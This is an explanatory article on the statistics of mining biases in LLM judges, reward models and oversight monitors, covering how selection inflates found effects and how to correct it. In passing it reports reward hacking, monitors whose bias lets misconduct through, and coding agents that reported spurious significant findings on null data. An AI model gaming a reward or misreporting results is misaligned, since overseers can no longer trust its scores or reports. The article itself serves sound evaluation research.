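# Biases of AI judges found and tested on the same data: how inflated they are and how to test them validly

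## How biases of AI judges are mined from data, and where selection enters

Developers of language models need more judgments of quality than they can afford to get from people, so they leave much of the judging to other models. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to pick the better of two responses or to grade a single one. A reward model gives each response a numerical score, and developers train other models to produce responses that score highly. Both can be biased towards responses that are long, flattering or formatted with bullet points, whatever their quality.

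Researchers now search for such biases with software, a practice called bias mining. The software checks many properties of the responses across thousands of past verdicts and reports the ones that seem to sway the outcome. The property at the top of the list got there partly through its real effect and partly through luck, so its measured effect is on average too large, a problem statisticians call the winner's curse. For the same reason, an ordinary significance test on the same data makes the finding look more certain than it is.

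### Evaluators and their verdicts

The usual raw material is the preference pair: a prompt, two responses to it and a verdict on which response is better. The verdict may come from a human annotator, an LLM judge or a reward model. A reward model scores the responses one at a time, and Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give the standard formula that turns two scores into a preference. If the responses score s₁ and s₂, the probability that the first one wins is

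P = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂)),

so equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of one point means 73%.

Oversight data differs in that the evaluator judges each transcript on its own. An evaluator is any person or system whose verdicts are under study, and a transcript is the record of what an AI system did during a task. A monitor flags the transcript as suspicious or clears it, while a grader marks the task as passed or failed. The statistics are much the same, with a flag rate or pass rate in place of a win rate.

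An unnoticed bias can do harm. A model in training learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, even if that is padding (reward hacking). A biased judge can put the wrong model at the top of a ranking. A monitor that more readily clears transcripts ending in a confident summary would let misconduct through.

Bharadwaj and colleagues measured the size of such biases. They rewrote responses to strengthen one property while keeping the rest roughly constant, then had reward models and LLM judges compare the two versions. The models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. LLM judges picked the flattering version roughly 75–85% of the time, while people picked it about half the time.

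The same team then fine-tuned reward models on extra examples in which the response with the unwanted property loses. The models' disagreement with people fell for vagueness, jargon and length, but rose for structured formatting (from 12.6% to 17.3%) and flattery (from 40.6% to 44.4%). Before this training, the models had not favoured either formatting or flattery more than people did, so the training overcorrected. Overstating a bias can therefore do harm, as missing one can, because a developer may train against something that needed no correction.

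### A generic mining pipeline

Earlier studies mostly tested biases that somebody had already thought of. Length, position (which response comes first) and concreteness recur in those studies, according to the survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026). Mining searches the data for biases instead of starting from a fixed list. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) does this for human preference data, and its method is a good template. The method has four steps if we include reporting the results.

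1. Obtain candidate features. A feature is a property by which two responses can differ, such as "uses bullet points". Software converts each response into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, which is a small neural network, then learns to rebuild each difference from a few recurring components. Each component is a candidate feature. Other systems ask a language model to read examples and propose features directly.
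2. Describe the features in words. A language model reads a handful of pairs in which a component is strong and writes down what separates the two responses. Another model applies that description to fresh pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if its answers do not match the component.
3. Measure the win-rate difference, which is how much more often a response wins when it has the feature, in percentage points. Movva and colleagues use a logistic regression that predicts the verdict from the feature and from the difference in word count. This keeps a feature that merely accompanies long answers from getting the credit for their length.
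4. Report the features with the largest differences.

The result is a correlation. Movva and colleagues say they cannot be sure that their features cause the annotators' choices, and correcting for selection does not remove this uncertainty. Bharadwaj and colleagues came closer to showing causation by rewriting a response and asking for a new judgment.

### Standard error, confidence interval and p-value

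Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked at 2,500 examples from a dataset used to train reward models. When only one of the two responses had list-style structure, human annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that this figure comes from 200 such pairs. The structured response then won 131 times and lost 69, a win-rate difference of 31 points (65.5% minus 34.5%).

A different sample of 200 pairs would have given a somewhat different number, and the standard error measures how large this variation typically is. For the share of wins, it is √(0.655 × 0.345 / 200), or 3.4 points. The win-rate difference changes by two points for each one-point change in the share, so its standard error is 6.7 points.

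A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from about 18 to 44 points. If a researcher repeatedly drew new sets of 200 pairs and computed an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true difference. That percentage is called the interval's coverage.

The null hypothesis is that structure makes no difference and each response wins half the time. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a difference at least as large as the observed one in either direction. Here it is below 1 in 10,000. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less. When there is no effect, a valid test gives a significant result in at most 5% of repetitions.

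All of these guarantees depend on the researcher having chosen to test structure before looking at the verdicts. If the researcher chose it because it was the most striking of fifty features in those verdicts, the guarantees no longer hold for the interval or the p-value. An analysis that ignores how the feature was selected is called naive.

### Where selection enters

Selection is any step at which the data influence which feature a researcher tests or reports. It can enter as early as when the software learns the features. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) compares methods that learn features from the embeddings alone with methods that first train a neural network to predict the judge's verdicts and then extract features from it. In the second kind, the verdicts shape the features before anyone measures a win rate.

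The most visible point is the choice among finished candidates, when the researcher ranks them by win-rate difference and keeps the top few.

Rewording a feature is easier to overlook. A researcher measures "uses lists", finds little, rereads the pairs and tries "uses numbered steps". The wording has changed only a little, but a different set of responses now counts as having the feature, and the researcher chose that set after seeing a result. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, discuss this problem in social science, where researchers write a codebook to sort documents into categories. They regard searching over codebooks as a more general version of recoding an experiment's variables until a result is significant. If a language model decides which responses have the feature, the researcher can also change its prompt. *Mitigating LLM-based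 p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) adds that registering a plan in advance, the traditional safeguard, offers little protection here, since anyone can run a released model, see the outcome and revise the analysis straight away.

Selection also enters at the last step, when researchers choose which results to show. Wedgwood and colleagues had 18 features with reliable descriptions. They focused on those where the win-rate difference varied significantly between human annotators and LLM judges, and put the full set in an appendix. This is a sensible way to write a paper, but it means the gaps in the main figure were chosen because they were large in that dataset.

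None of this requires intent to mislead. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) point out that when an AI agent analyses data, inspecting the data or revising the analysis after seeing its results is enough to break the usual statistical guarantee. When they gave four frontier agents simulated data containing no effects and asked for a compelling finding, the agents reported significant results between 54% and 98% of the time.

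### Features fixed before and after the verdicts

The right correction depends above all on whether the person or program that chose the feature had already seen the AI judge's verdicts.

If a judge decided every pair by tossing a coin, software that learns 32 features from the text of the responses would find the same 32 however the coins fell. The ordinary p-value for any one of them, taken alone, is therefore valid. A researcher who reports the feature with the largest effect needs to correct only for choosing it from 32, because the verdicts did not affect which features were on the list. The method of Movva and colleagues is of this kind, since its steps for learning and describing features do not use the preference labels.

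The principle is familiar in other fields. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues write in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* that analysing a selected part of brain imaging data is justified if the result is statistically independent of the selection criterion under the null hypothesis. Geneticists rely on the same principle when they drop genes with low average activity before testing which genes differ between conditions. *Moderated estimation of fold change and dispersion for RNA-seq data with DESeq2*, which describes a widely used program for such tests, argues that this filter does not change the false positive rate because the average is independent of the test result when the gene does not differ between conditions. A bias miner can likewise discard every feature that appears in fewer than 1% of pairs, because counting appearances does not use the judge's verdicts.

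If the software sees the coin tosses before it proposes features that separate winners from losers, different tosses would have produced different features. There is then no fixed list of features to count, and a correction for only the few that the software did propose will be too small. Gunsilius and colleagues found that their agents often adjusted their own p-values for the number of analyses, but the adjustment failed because the set of analyses depended on the data.

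Kriegeskorte and colleagues note that in a space of 100 dimensions, a flat boundary can always separate 100 data points into two groups without error, even if both groups come from the same distribution. Embeddings also have many dimensions, so a feature fitted to a judge's verdicts can seem to explain them very well even if the verdicts are unrelated to the embeddings.

Egami and colleagues identify a further problem with what the researcher is measuring. If the codebook depends on the outcomes, changing the outcome for one document changes the codebook, and with it the categories of other documents. With preference pairs, a different verdict on pair 17 could alter the feature and so change whether the response in pair 40 counts as having it. The pairs are then no longer independent evidence, and the usual formula for the standard error is no longer justified.

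The wording of a feature can come to depend on the verdicts without anyone noticing, even when the component it describes does not. This happens if the prompt for describing the component also marks which response won, or if a researcher rewords the feature after seeing its win-rate difference.

### Unconditional and conditional coverage

When a researcher picks a feature by searching the data, "95% coverage" can mean two things. Suppose the researcher repeats the whole study many times, including the search, and each time computes an interval for the feature that came out on top. Unconditional coverage means that at least 95% of all these intervals contain the truth, whichever features were picked. Conditional coverage means that this holds separately for each feature, so at least 95% of the intervals must contain the truth among the repetitions in which "uses bullet points" came out on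 top, and likewise for every other feature. An interval with conditional coverage also has unconditional coverage, because an average of numbers that are all at least 95% is at least 95%, but an interval with unconditional coverage may lack conditional coverage.

*Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) shows the gap with a simulation. One candidate has a true effect of 4, the others have an effect of 0, and each measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The analyst picks the candidate with the largest measured value and computes either an ordinary 90% interval for it or one widened to account for the number of candidates.

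| Share of intervals that contain the truth (target: 90%) | Ordinary interval | Widened interval |
|---|---|---|
| All repetitions | 85.2% | 98.3% |
| Repetitions in which the truly largest candidate came out on top | 93.6% | 100% |
| Repetitions in which another candidate came out on top | 0% | 81.1% |

On average, the widened interval contains the true effect more often than its target rate, but it falls below that rate when the analyst has picked the wrong candidate. A candidate with no effect is picked only when chance makes its measured effect unusually large, so an interval centred on that measurement tends to miss zero.

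Neufeld and colleagues therefore prefer conditional coverage. They give the example of a government that adopts whichever programme did best in a trial. With only an average guarantee, the government is most likely to be misled about the programme's benefit when it has also adopted the wrong programme. A developer who retrains a reward model against one reported bias is in much the same position. Neufeld and colleagues accept that there is room for disagreement, and that conditional coverage can be so strict that a test has almost no chance of detecting a real effect. In such cases, an average guarantee may be more realistic.

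### Earlier warnings

Statisticians call using the same data to choose a question and to answer it double dipping. Warnings about it go back at least to 1949, when Koopmans wrote in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* that "we constantly take hints from the data" about which hypotheses to test on those same data (quoted by Neufeld and colleagues). In *The Little Bootstrap and Other Methods for Dimensionality Selection in Regression* (1992), Breiman called it "a quiet scandal in the statistical community" that analysts chose a regression model by its fit to the data and then reported the standard measures of fit as if they had not chosen it that way. Kriegeskorte and colleagues checked all 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found at least one circular analysis of this sort in 57 of them.

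## How much selection inflates a bias: the calculation

Testing many features can make even an unbiased judge appear biased, and the expected size of the largest apparent bias can be calculated. Suppose an LLM judge has no bias, so that a response with any given feature wins half the time in the long run. A researcher tests 200 features on this judge, each on 2,000 pairs in which only one response has the feature. The share of pairs won by the response with the feature has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 2,000), or 1.1 percentage points. The difference in win rate between responses with and without the feature has twice that standard error, or 2.2 points. Assume for now that the features are independent, meaning that the chance error in one feature's result is unrelated to the error in another's.

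### The largest of 200 estimates

A single test on this judge gives a p-value below 0.05 in 5% of repetitions. The probability that all 200 p-values are above 0.05 is 0.95^200, or about 0.00004, so at least one significant result is practically certain. The chance of at least one is 81% with 32 features and 23% with five. On average, ten of the 200 features are significant, with win-rate differences of about 5 points in either direction.

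Russo and Zou (2015) point out in *How much does your data exploration overfit?* that when all null hypotheses are true, the smallest of m independent p-values averages 1/(m + 1). For 200 features, that is about 0.005, well below the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

The expected size of the largest difference comes from a formula that finance researchers use to judge the best of many trading strategies. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) applies it to strategies for trading on markets. In standard errors, the best of N independent candidates with no real merit is expected to reach about

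(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne)),

where Φ⁻¹(q) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability q, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. A bias miner cares about features that the judge dislikes as well as those it likes, so each feature has two chances to stand out and N is 400. The formula then gives 3.0 standard errors. The top feature seems to win (or lose) 53.3% of its pairs, a win-rate difference of 6.7 points that is entirely luck.

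An ordinary 95% interval around 6.7 points runs from 2.3 to 11.1. It excludes the true value of zero, as such an interval always does when the p-value is below 0.05. The ordinary interval for the top feature therefore contains the true value in fewer than one in 28,000 repetitions.

The expected largest difference grows slowly with the length of the list, from 5.3 points for 32 features to 8.1 points for 2,000. Many texts approximate the formula with √(2 ln N), but Hu and Tang (2026) warn in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that this is accurate only for large N. It gives 1.67 standard errors instead of 1.03 for the best of four candidates, and 3.5 instead of 3.0 for the best of 400.

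Halving the inflation takes four times as many pairs, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) derives a sizing rule of this kind for leaderboards, where selection also inflates the top model's score. For the unbiased judge, the rule implies that the researcher would need about 90,000 pairs per feature to reduce the largest chance difference to one point.

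### Small biases that are reported only when significant

Most judges have biases, many of them small. Suppose a feature's true win-rate difference is 2.2 points, or one standard error, and the researcher reports it only if the p-value is below 0.05. To be reported, the measured difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors, or 4.4 points, so any difference the researcher reports is at least about twice the true one.

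Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, give the exact average. Let θ be the size of the true effect and c the threshold for reporting, both in standard errors. The reported size then exceeds the true one by an average of

[φ(c − θ) + φ(c + θ) − 2θ(1 − Φ(c + θ))] / [2 − Φ(c − θ) − Φ(c + θ)]

standard errors, where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ the area to its left. The denominator is the test's power, which is the probability that it gives a significant result. For θ = 1 and c = 1.96 the formula gives 0.2535 / 0.1701, or 1.49. The reported effect therefore averages 2.49 standard errors, about 2.5 times the truth.

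The same calculation for other true effects, again with 2,000 pairs, gives this table:

| True win-rate difference | Chance of a significant result | Average reported difference | Reported ÷ true | Significant results whose 95% interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 points | 8% | 5.4 points | 4.8 | 60% |
| 2.2 points | 17% | 5.6 points | 2.5 | 84% |
| 4.5 points | 52% | 6.2 points | 1.4 | 95% |
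| 6.7 points | 85% | 7.3 points | 1.1 | 97% |
| 8.9 points | 98% | 9.1 points | 1.0 | 97% |

The true differences in the first three rows vary fourfold, but the reported ones are nearly the same. If a researcher reports a difference because it was significant, its expected size is 5 or 6 points whether the true bias is 0, 1 or 4 points.

Van Zwet and Cator prove that the ratio of reported to true effect depends only on the true effect divided by its standard error, and that it falls steadily as that number grows. They also prove that confidence intervals for significant results contain the true effect too rarely whenever the true effect is smaller than the significance threshold, which corresponds to a power of about 50% or less. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020), on randomized clinical trials, gives a ratio of about 2.9 at 13% power.

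A stricter threshold increases the exaggeration. A researcher who tests 200 features might correct for their number by requiring a p-value below 0.05 / 200, or 0.00025. This protects well against false findings, but the measured difference must then reach 3.7 standard errors. A feature with a true difference of 2.2 points will seldom pass, and when it does, the reported difference averages 8.9 points, four times the true difference.

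### How the inflation fades as the signal grows

A bias much larger than all the others needs hardly any correction. Neufeld and colleagues show this with a second version of their simulation, in which 99 of 100 candidates have no effect and the other has a true effect of 0, 3.5 or 7 standard errors. The table gives the coverage of the ordinary 90% interval for the top candidate, over 2,000 simulated datasets per setting. It also gives the equivalent effects for a judge with 2,000 pairs per feature, and the average overestimate that follows from the set-up.

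| Signal | True effect of the one real candidate | As a win-rate difference | Coverage of the 90% interval | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 standard errors | 0 points | 0.0085 | 2.5 standard errors |
| Medium | 3.5 standard errors | 7.8 points | 0.779 | 0.7 standard errors |
| Strong | 7 standard errors | 15.7 points | 0.888 | almost 0 |

With no signal, the interval contains zero only if the largest of the 100 values is below 1.645, which has a probability of 0.95^100, or 0.6%. With a medium signal, one of the 99 candidates with no true bias still has the largest value about one time in six, and its interval then almost always excludes the true value of zero. With a strong signal, the same candidate has the largest value in almost every dataset, so the ordinary interval is nearly right, as it would be if the analyst had chosen that candidate in advance.

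Mined lists rarely look like this simulation, because many features have some effect and few stand far apart. Hu and Tang's model covers that situation. They studied language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version that scores best, but the algebra carries over. Suppose the true effects of the 200 features are spread around zero in a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and each measurement has standard error e. On average, the real part of any measured effect is then

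s² / (s² + e²),

and this holds for the top feature too. If s equals e, half of what the researcher measures is real. The top feature would show a difference of about 9.4 points, of which 4.7 are luck. If s is three times e, 90% is real.

The researcher can estimate s from the data, since the variance of all 200 measured effects should be about s² + e², and e is known. Multiplying each measured effect by the fraction above is called shrinkage. Van Zwet and Cator show that it removes the winner's curse on average, however the researcher picks the feature, if the assumed distribution of true effects is right. That condition is a weakness, because in Hu and Tang's experiments, when a few true effects were extreme, assuming a normal distribution made measured gains look more reliable than they were.

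### What correlation between features changes

Real features overlap. A response with bullet points is more likely to have headings and to be long, so if the bulleted responses happen to win, the long ones probably do too. This overlap makes false positives cluster, so that some searches produce thirty and others none, but the average is still ten among 200 features, and the p-value of any single feature is unchanged. Overlap lowers both the chance of at least one false positive and the expected size of the largest difference.

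At the extreme, a list of 200 rewordings of one feature amounts to a single test. For lists between that extreme and fully independent features, Hu and Tang separate the error that all candidates share from the error particular to each. The shared error raises or lowers every candidate equally and doesn't affect which one wins, so only the particular error inflates the winner. If every pair of features has a correlation of ρ, the inflation is √(1 − ρ) times its value for independent features. Even if no feature had any effect, a researcher who picked the largest positive difference among 200 would get, on average, 2.7 standard errors when ρ is 0, 1.9 when it is 0.5 and 0.9 when it is 0.9.

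Zhang (2013), in *Rank-Extreme Association of Gaussian Vectors and Low-Rank Detection*, considers another kind of overlap, in which the estimates for p features are all weighted sums of the same d underlying quantities. For large p and d, the largest estimate stays below about √(d(1 − p^(−2/(d−1)))) standard errors. With d = 10, this limit is 2.6 for 200 features and 3.0 for 10,000. The limit never exceeds √10, or about 3.2, however many features the researcher tests.

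When differences in either direction count, selection from a list of a given length inflates a bias most if the features are independent. The 6.7 points calculated above is therefore too high for a list whose features overlap a lot. This applies only to lists that were complete before anyone saw the verdicts.

### Fitting a feature to the verdicts

Some methods use the verdicts to construct a feature instead of choosing one from a list. If each response is embedded as 1,536 numbers, a common size, then each pair of responses has 1,536 differences. A direction assigns a weight to each difference, and the weighted sum is a score that can serve as a feature. The software looks for the direction whose score best predicts which response won.

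Russo and Zou work through a problem with the same mathematics. For the unbiased judge, it goes as follows.

1. Measure how strongly each of the 1,536 numbers is associated with winning, and divide by the standard error to get a z-score. Since the judge has no bias, each z-score is pure noise with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. (This assumes that the numbers are uncorrelated and on the same scale, which a suitable transformation can ensure.)
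2. Choose weights whose squares add up to 1. The z-score of the combined feature is then the weighted sum of the separate z-scores.
3. This sum is largest when the weights are proportional to the z-scores themselves, so every bit of luck counts in the same direction. It then equals the square root of the sum of the squared z-scores.
4. Each squared z-score averages 1, so the sum averages 1,536, and its square root is about 39.

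Picking the best single number out of the 1,536 would have given a z-score of about 3.6. *Valid post-selection inference* (Berk, Brown and colleagues, 2013) describes the same contrast in regression: the z-score needed for significance grows like √(2 ln d) when choosing among d unrelated variables, but like √d when any weighted combination is allowed. An ordinary test would give a z-score of 39 a p-value of around 10^−335, although the judge has no bias. Under the method that Berk and colleagues take from the statistician Scheffé, which accounts for every possible combination, a z-score would have to exceed about 40 to be significant.

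The fit also looks good by R², the share of the variation in the verdicts that the score accounts for. R² equals the squared z-score divided by the number of pairs n, so its expected value is about d/n, which is 77% for 2,000 pairs.

Larger datasets reduce this inflation but don't eliminate it. Wedgwood and colleagues had over 27,000 pairs. With that many verdicts from an unbiased judge, the best direction would have an R² of only 5.7%, but the response with the higher score would still win about 60% of the pairs, a win-rate difference of about 19 points. The fitted direction would have no predictive power on new pairs. On data of the same size, the largest win-rate difference among 200 listed features would be 1.8 points.

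Methods used in practice usually penalise large weights or allow only a few components, which limits how much they can fit noise. The inflation then lies between the two figures, but neither formula gives its size.

### A limit on the bias of any search

A language model that reads winning and losing responses and proposes a feature in words is also somewhere in between. It does not choose from a written list, and it does not optimise 1,536 weights. Russo and Zou derived a limit that covers this case, along with searches by people and by programs. If σ is the standard error of each estimate, the average overstatement of the reported effect is at most

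σ √(2I).

Here I is the mutual information, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), between the choice of feature and the measured effects. It measures how strongly the choice depends on those effects. The true effects are the same in every repetition, so the measured effects differ between repetitions only by luck, and I therefore measures how much luck determines which feature the researcher reports. If the researcher chose the feature in advance or on separate data, both I and the limit are zero. With m features to choose from, I is at most ln m.

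For the unbiased judge, searching 200 features in two directions gives a limit of √(2 ln 400), or 3.5 standard errors, slightly above the expected inflation of 3.0. When one feature has a much larger effect than the rest, the search selects it nearly every time, so I is close to zero and the limit shrinks. This agrees with the simulation by Neufeld and colleagues.

A proposal in words can be treated as a choice from all the sentences the model might have written. Ten words from a vocabulary of 1,000 can form 10^30 sentences, so I is at most 69 and the overstatement is at most 11.8 standard errors, or 26 points for the judge with 2,000 pairs. That limit is far below the 39 standard errors of the fitted direction, but still too high to be reassuring. The true figure is probably much lower, because a model would propose only a tiny fraction of those sentences.

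The result is most useful for searches that run in rounds, in which each test depends on earlier results. Russo and Zou prove that the information from successive rounds adds up. Suppose a program learns only whether each feature it tries is significant. Ten such answers can lead it to any of 2^10, or 1,024, different features. Even if it tested only ten, the limit on the inflation is the same as for choosing among 1,024, which is 3.7 standard errors, or 8.3 points. After twenty rounds, the limit is 11.8 points.

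An analyst can learn more from exact results than from yes-or-no answers. After seeing the precise effects of k features, the analyst can combine those features into a new one, as in the fitted direction, and the error can then grow like √k. Russo and Zou show that adding random noise to every result, in amounts that increase with each round, slows the growth to the fourth root of k. Over 100 rounds, the error then grows by a factor of about 3 instead of 10, ignoring constants.

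The limit is hard to use in practice because nobody knows I for a human analyst or a language model. It also covers only the average overstatement, so it does not provide a confidence interval. Russo and Zou's version for p-values is weak, allowing a false positive rate of 26% at the 0.05 level even if I is only 0.1. *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (2016) improves on that correction substantially. The limit also assumes that extreme errors are no more common than in a normal distribution. Win rates satisfy this assumption, but differences in reward model scores may not. For such cases, *Dependence Measures Bounding the Exploration Bias for General Measurements* (2016) replaces mutual information with other measures.

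*Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability* (Zrnic and Jordan, 2022) does obtain intervals from a related idea. Its method adds noise to the measured effects before picking the largest, so the choice depends less on the data and the interval needs a smaller correction. For 200 features, one setting of the method gives a 95% interval that extends 2.6 standard errors to either side, compared with 3.7 for an interval widened to account for all 200 candidates. But the noise at that setting averages nearly 8 standard errors, or 17 points for the judge with 2,000 pairs, so only a bias much larger than that would reliably be picked as the largest.

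## How much selection inflates a score: measurements on language models

In 2026 several research teams measured how much selection inflates a score, most directly by rescoring the winner of a search on new items. They selected prompts or models by accuracy, while researchers looking for judge biases select features by win-rate difference, so the results apply to judge biases only by analogy. The arithmetic is the same because in both cases researchers report the largest of a set of noisy estimates. A direct measurement would compare the size of each judge bias in the data where it was found with its size in new verdicts.

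### A model that rewrites its own instructions

Hu and Tang made the most detailed measurements. Their loop starts from a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question", and repeats three steps for 20 generations.

1. The model reads its current instruction and four questions that it got wrong, and writes four new versions of the instruction.
2. The program scores each version on a selection set, which stays the same throughout the run.
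3. The program keeps the best version if it scores higher than the current instruction.

Hu and Tang fixed the design of their main study in writing before the first run. They used small open-weight Qwen models on three tasks: sorting questions by type, sorting messages from bank customers, and school mathematics. The selection set had 16, 64 or 256 questions, and the held-out test set had 600 others.

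With 16 questions, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on the selection set than on the held-out test, depending on the model and task. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On the bank messages, the reported gain from loops with 16 questions averaged 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

The table gives averages over all the tasks. The second column shows the inflation after 11 to 20 generations, minus any gap the starting instruction already had. The last two columns cover only rewrites the loop accepted in its first generation, when it had not yet used the selection set for any decision.

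| Questions in selection set | Inflation in later generations | Overstated gain, first generation | Overstated gain predicted by formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 13.6 points | 9.1 points | 9.0 points |
| 64 | 7.2 points | 3.2 points | 3.8 points |
| 256 | 1.7 points | 0.1 points | 1.3 points |

The formula does well on average but can be far off for a single task. On the bank messages with 16 questions, it predicted an overstatement of 7.0 points, but the loops overstated their gains by 12.9 points.

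The inflation in later generations roughly halves from 16 to 64 questions, as one would expect of pure noise, but then falls to about a quarter. Hu and Tang's formula suggests why. For the best of K candidates on a fresh selection set, the average overstatement is

κ e² / √(s² + e²),

where s is the spread of the true effects, e is the measurement error particular to each candidate, and κ is the expected largest of K standard normal values (1.03 for four). If e is much larger than s, this is about κe, which halves when the number of items quadruples. If e is much smaller than s, it is about κe²/s, which falls to a quarter. The formula does not strictly apply to a selection set that the loop reuses, but the measurements follow the same pattern.

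### How well the formula predicts the real share of a lead

Hu and Tang also tested the earlier formula for the real share of a measured lead, s² / (s² + e²). They randomly divided the held-out questions into a mock selection set of 8 to 256 questions and a remainder, then picked each generation's best instruction on the mock set and compared its lead over the generation's average on both parts. Across nine settings, with 200 random divisions, the formula's prediction of the real share was off by 0.064 on average. Using the actual distribution of effects instead of a normal one reduced the error to 0.034. With 16 questions in the mock set, 1% to 51% of the lead was real.

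These predictions relied on held-out scores, which a working loop does not have. When Hu and Tang estimated the share from a loop's own scores, the average error was 0.10. The estimates were still useful. With 16 questions, the winners' average lead was 5.0 points too high before shrinkage and within 0.6 points of the held-out value after it. However, an estimate from a single run is much less reliable.

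Shrinkage cannot remove an error that all the candidates share. Over 151 complete runs with 16 questions, it largely removed the average overstatement, but the average error in individual settings still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions deals with this problem. It removed the average bias and cut the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points, using 128 evaluations, a tenth of what the loop itself uses.

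Using an uninflated estimate did not lead to better choices. Hu and Tang chose an instruction on half of the selection set and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. With 16 questions, the final instructions scored 1.6 points lower on held-out data than those chosen by keeping the highest scorer, though the difference could be due to chance.

Selection also inflates scores in existing tools for improving prompts. With 16 validation questions, the reported gain from the prompt optimizer GEPA on the bank messages was 18.8 points, while the real gain was 1.2. With 256 questions, the reported and real gains differed by at most 3 points on every task. Part of this difference arises because GEPA can try more candidates when each is scored on fewer questions. In longer runs, it collected 91 candidates with 16 questions and 9 with 256.

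### The number of candidates

In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use a simulation to isolate the effect of the number of candidate prompts. Every prompt has the same true score, about 60%, and is tested on the same 500 questions. The researcher reports the highest score. The right-hand column below shows what the theory of the maximum predicts for this set-up. Some questions are harder than others for every prompt, which gives the prompts' scores a correlation of about 0.23 and leaves each with a separate error of 1.9 points.

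| Number of prompts | Average overstatement in the simulation | Expected from theory |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 points | 1.6 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points | 2.2 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points | 3.0 points |
| 20 | 3.7 points | 3.6 points |
| 50 | 4.0 points | 4.3 points |

In a similar simulation, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true value 95.7% of the time with one prompt and 49.3% of the time with 50. With 50 prompts, every interval that missed the true value lay entirely above it. Unequal searching also distorts comparisons. When one of two equally good systems had 50 prompts to choose from and the other had three, the first got the higher reported score 94% of the time.

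Zhang and colleagues' correction splits the questions at random into two halves. It gives more weight to prompts that score higher on one half, then computes the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the other half. It repeats this for several random splits and averages the results. In the simulation with up to 50 prompts, this estimate was within about 0.4 points of its target.

Their results for real prompts are harder to interpret. They tuned prompts for eleven models on questions in mathematics and law, and the best prompt's score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value. But that reference is an average of all the shortlisted prompts' scores with nearly equal weights, so some of the gap may come from the best prompt really being better than the others. In a second analysis, with a separate target for each method, the best prompt's score was only 0.22 points too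 high. That analysis treats the observed scores as the truth, so it cannot detect luck in them.

### The top of a leaderboard

A leaderboard selects among models instead of prompts. Xu and colleagues estimated that the top score was inflated by 0.09 to 3.86 points on 14 leaderboards, and by more than one point on seven of them. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on 500 software tasks, two models tied for the lead at 79.2%, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 points. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points.

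Their method estimates the inflation by repeating the selection on random samples of the tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, it works as follows.

1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and rank the models on this sample.
2. Take the model that comes first and subtract its score on all 500 tasks from its score on the sample.
3. Average this difference over 5,000 samples.
4. Multiply by √(268/500), or 0.73, because a smaller sample has more noise and therefore more inflation.

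The samples are smaller than the full set to reduce the effect of chance differences on the ranking. Two equally good models will score slightly differently on 500 tasks, and in samples of that size the one that happened to score higher would rank first too often. In smaller samples the noise is larger relative to the gap, so each model ranks first closer to half the time.

Xu and colleagues checked the correction by ranking the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring the winner on the other half. The correction reduced the average error from 2.38 to 0.73 points. In a simulation modelled on SWE-bench Verified, with known true scores, it reduced the error from 1.41 to 0.21. They warn that the method can correct too little or too much when the real differences between models are about as large as the noise.

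Selection inflates a score more when the candidates are close, as two of the leaderboards show. Each compares seven models on 114 tasks from Tau2-Bench, a test of customer-service agents. In the retail test, the method could not separate the top five models, and the estimated inflation was 2.2 points. In the telecom test, one model was clearly ahead, and the estimate was 0.2 points. The telecom leader scored 98%, and scores near 100% have less noise, but that explains only part of the difference.

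### When the number of candidates is unknown

All these corrections require the losing candidates' scores, which readers often do not have. Singh and colleagues report that before one release, Meta privately tested 27 variants of its Llama 4 model on a public ranking platform and released the best. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, cite this case and propose a way to judge a published lead without knowing the number of variants, by calculating how many the developer could have tried before the lead stopped being significant.

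The lead needed for significance depends on how similar the variants are, because near-copies add few chances of a high score by luck. With a single variant, a lead of about 1.6 standard errors is significant in a one-sided test. In Yang and Chen's examples, 27 related variants require the same lead as 5 to 19 independent ones, which is 2.3 to 2.8 standard errors. The output is a curve of the largest tolerable number of variants for each assumed correlation between them. The assumed correlation must hold even for the least similar pair, because one unusual variant among many near-copies still adds a chance of a high score by luck.

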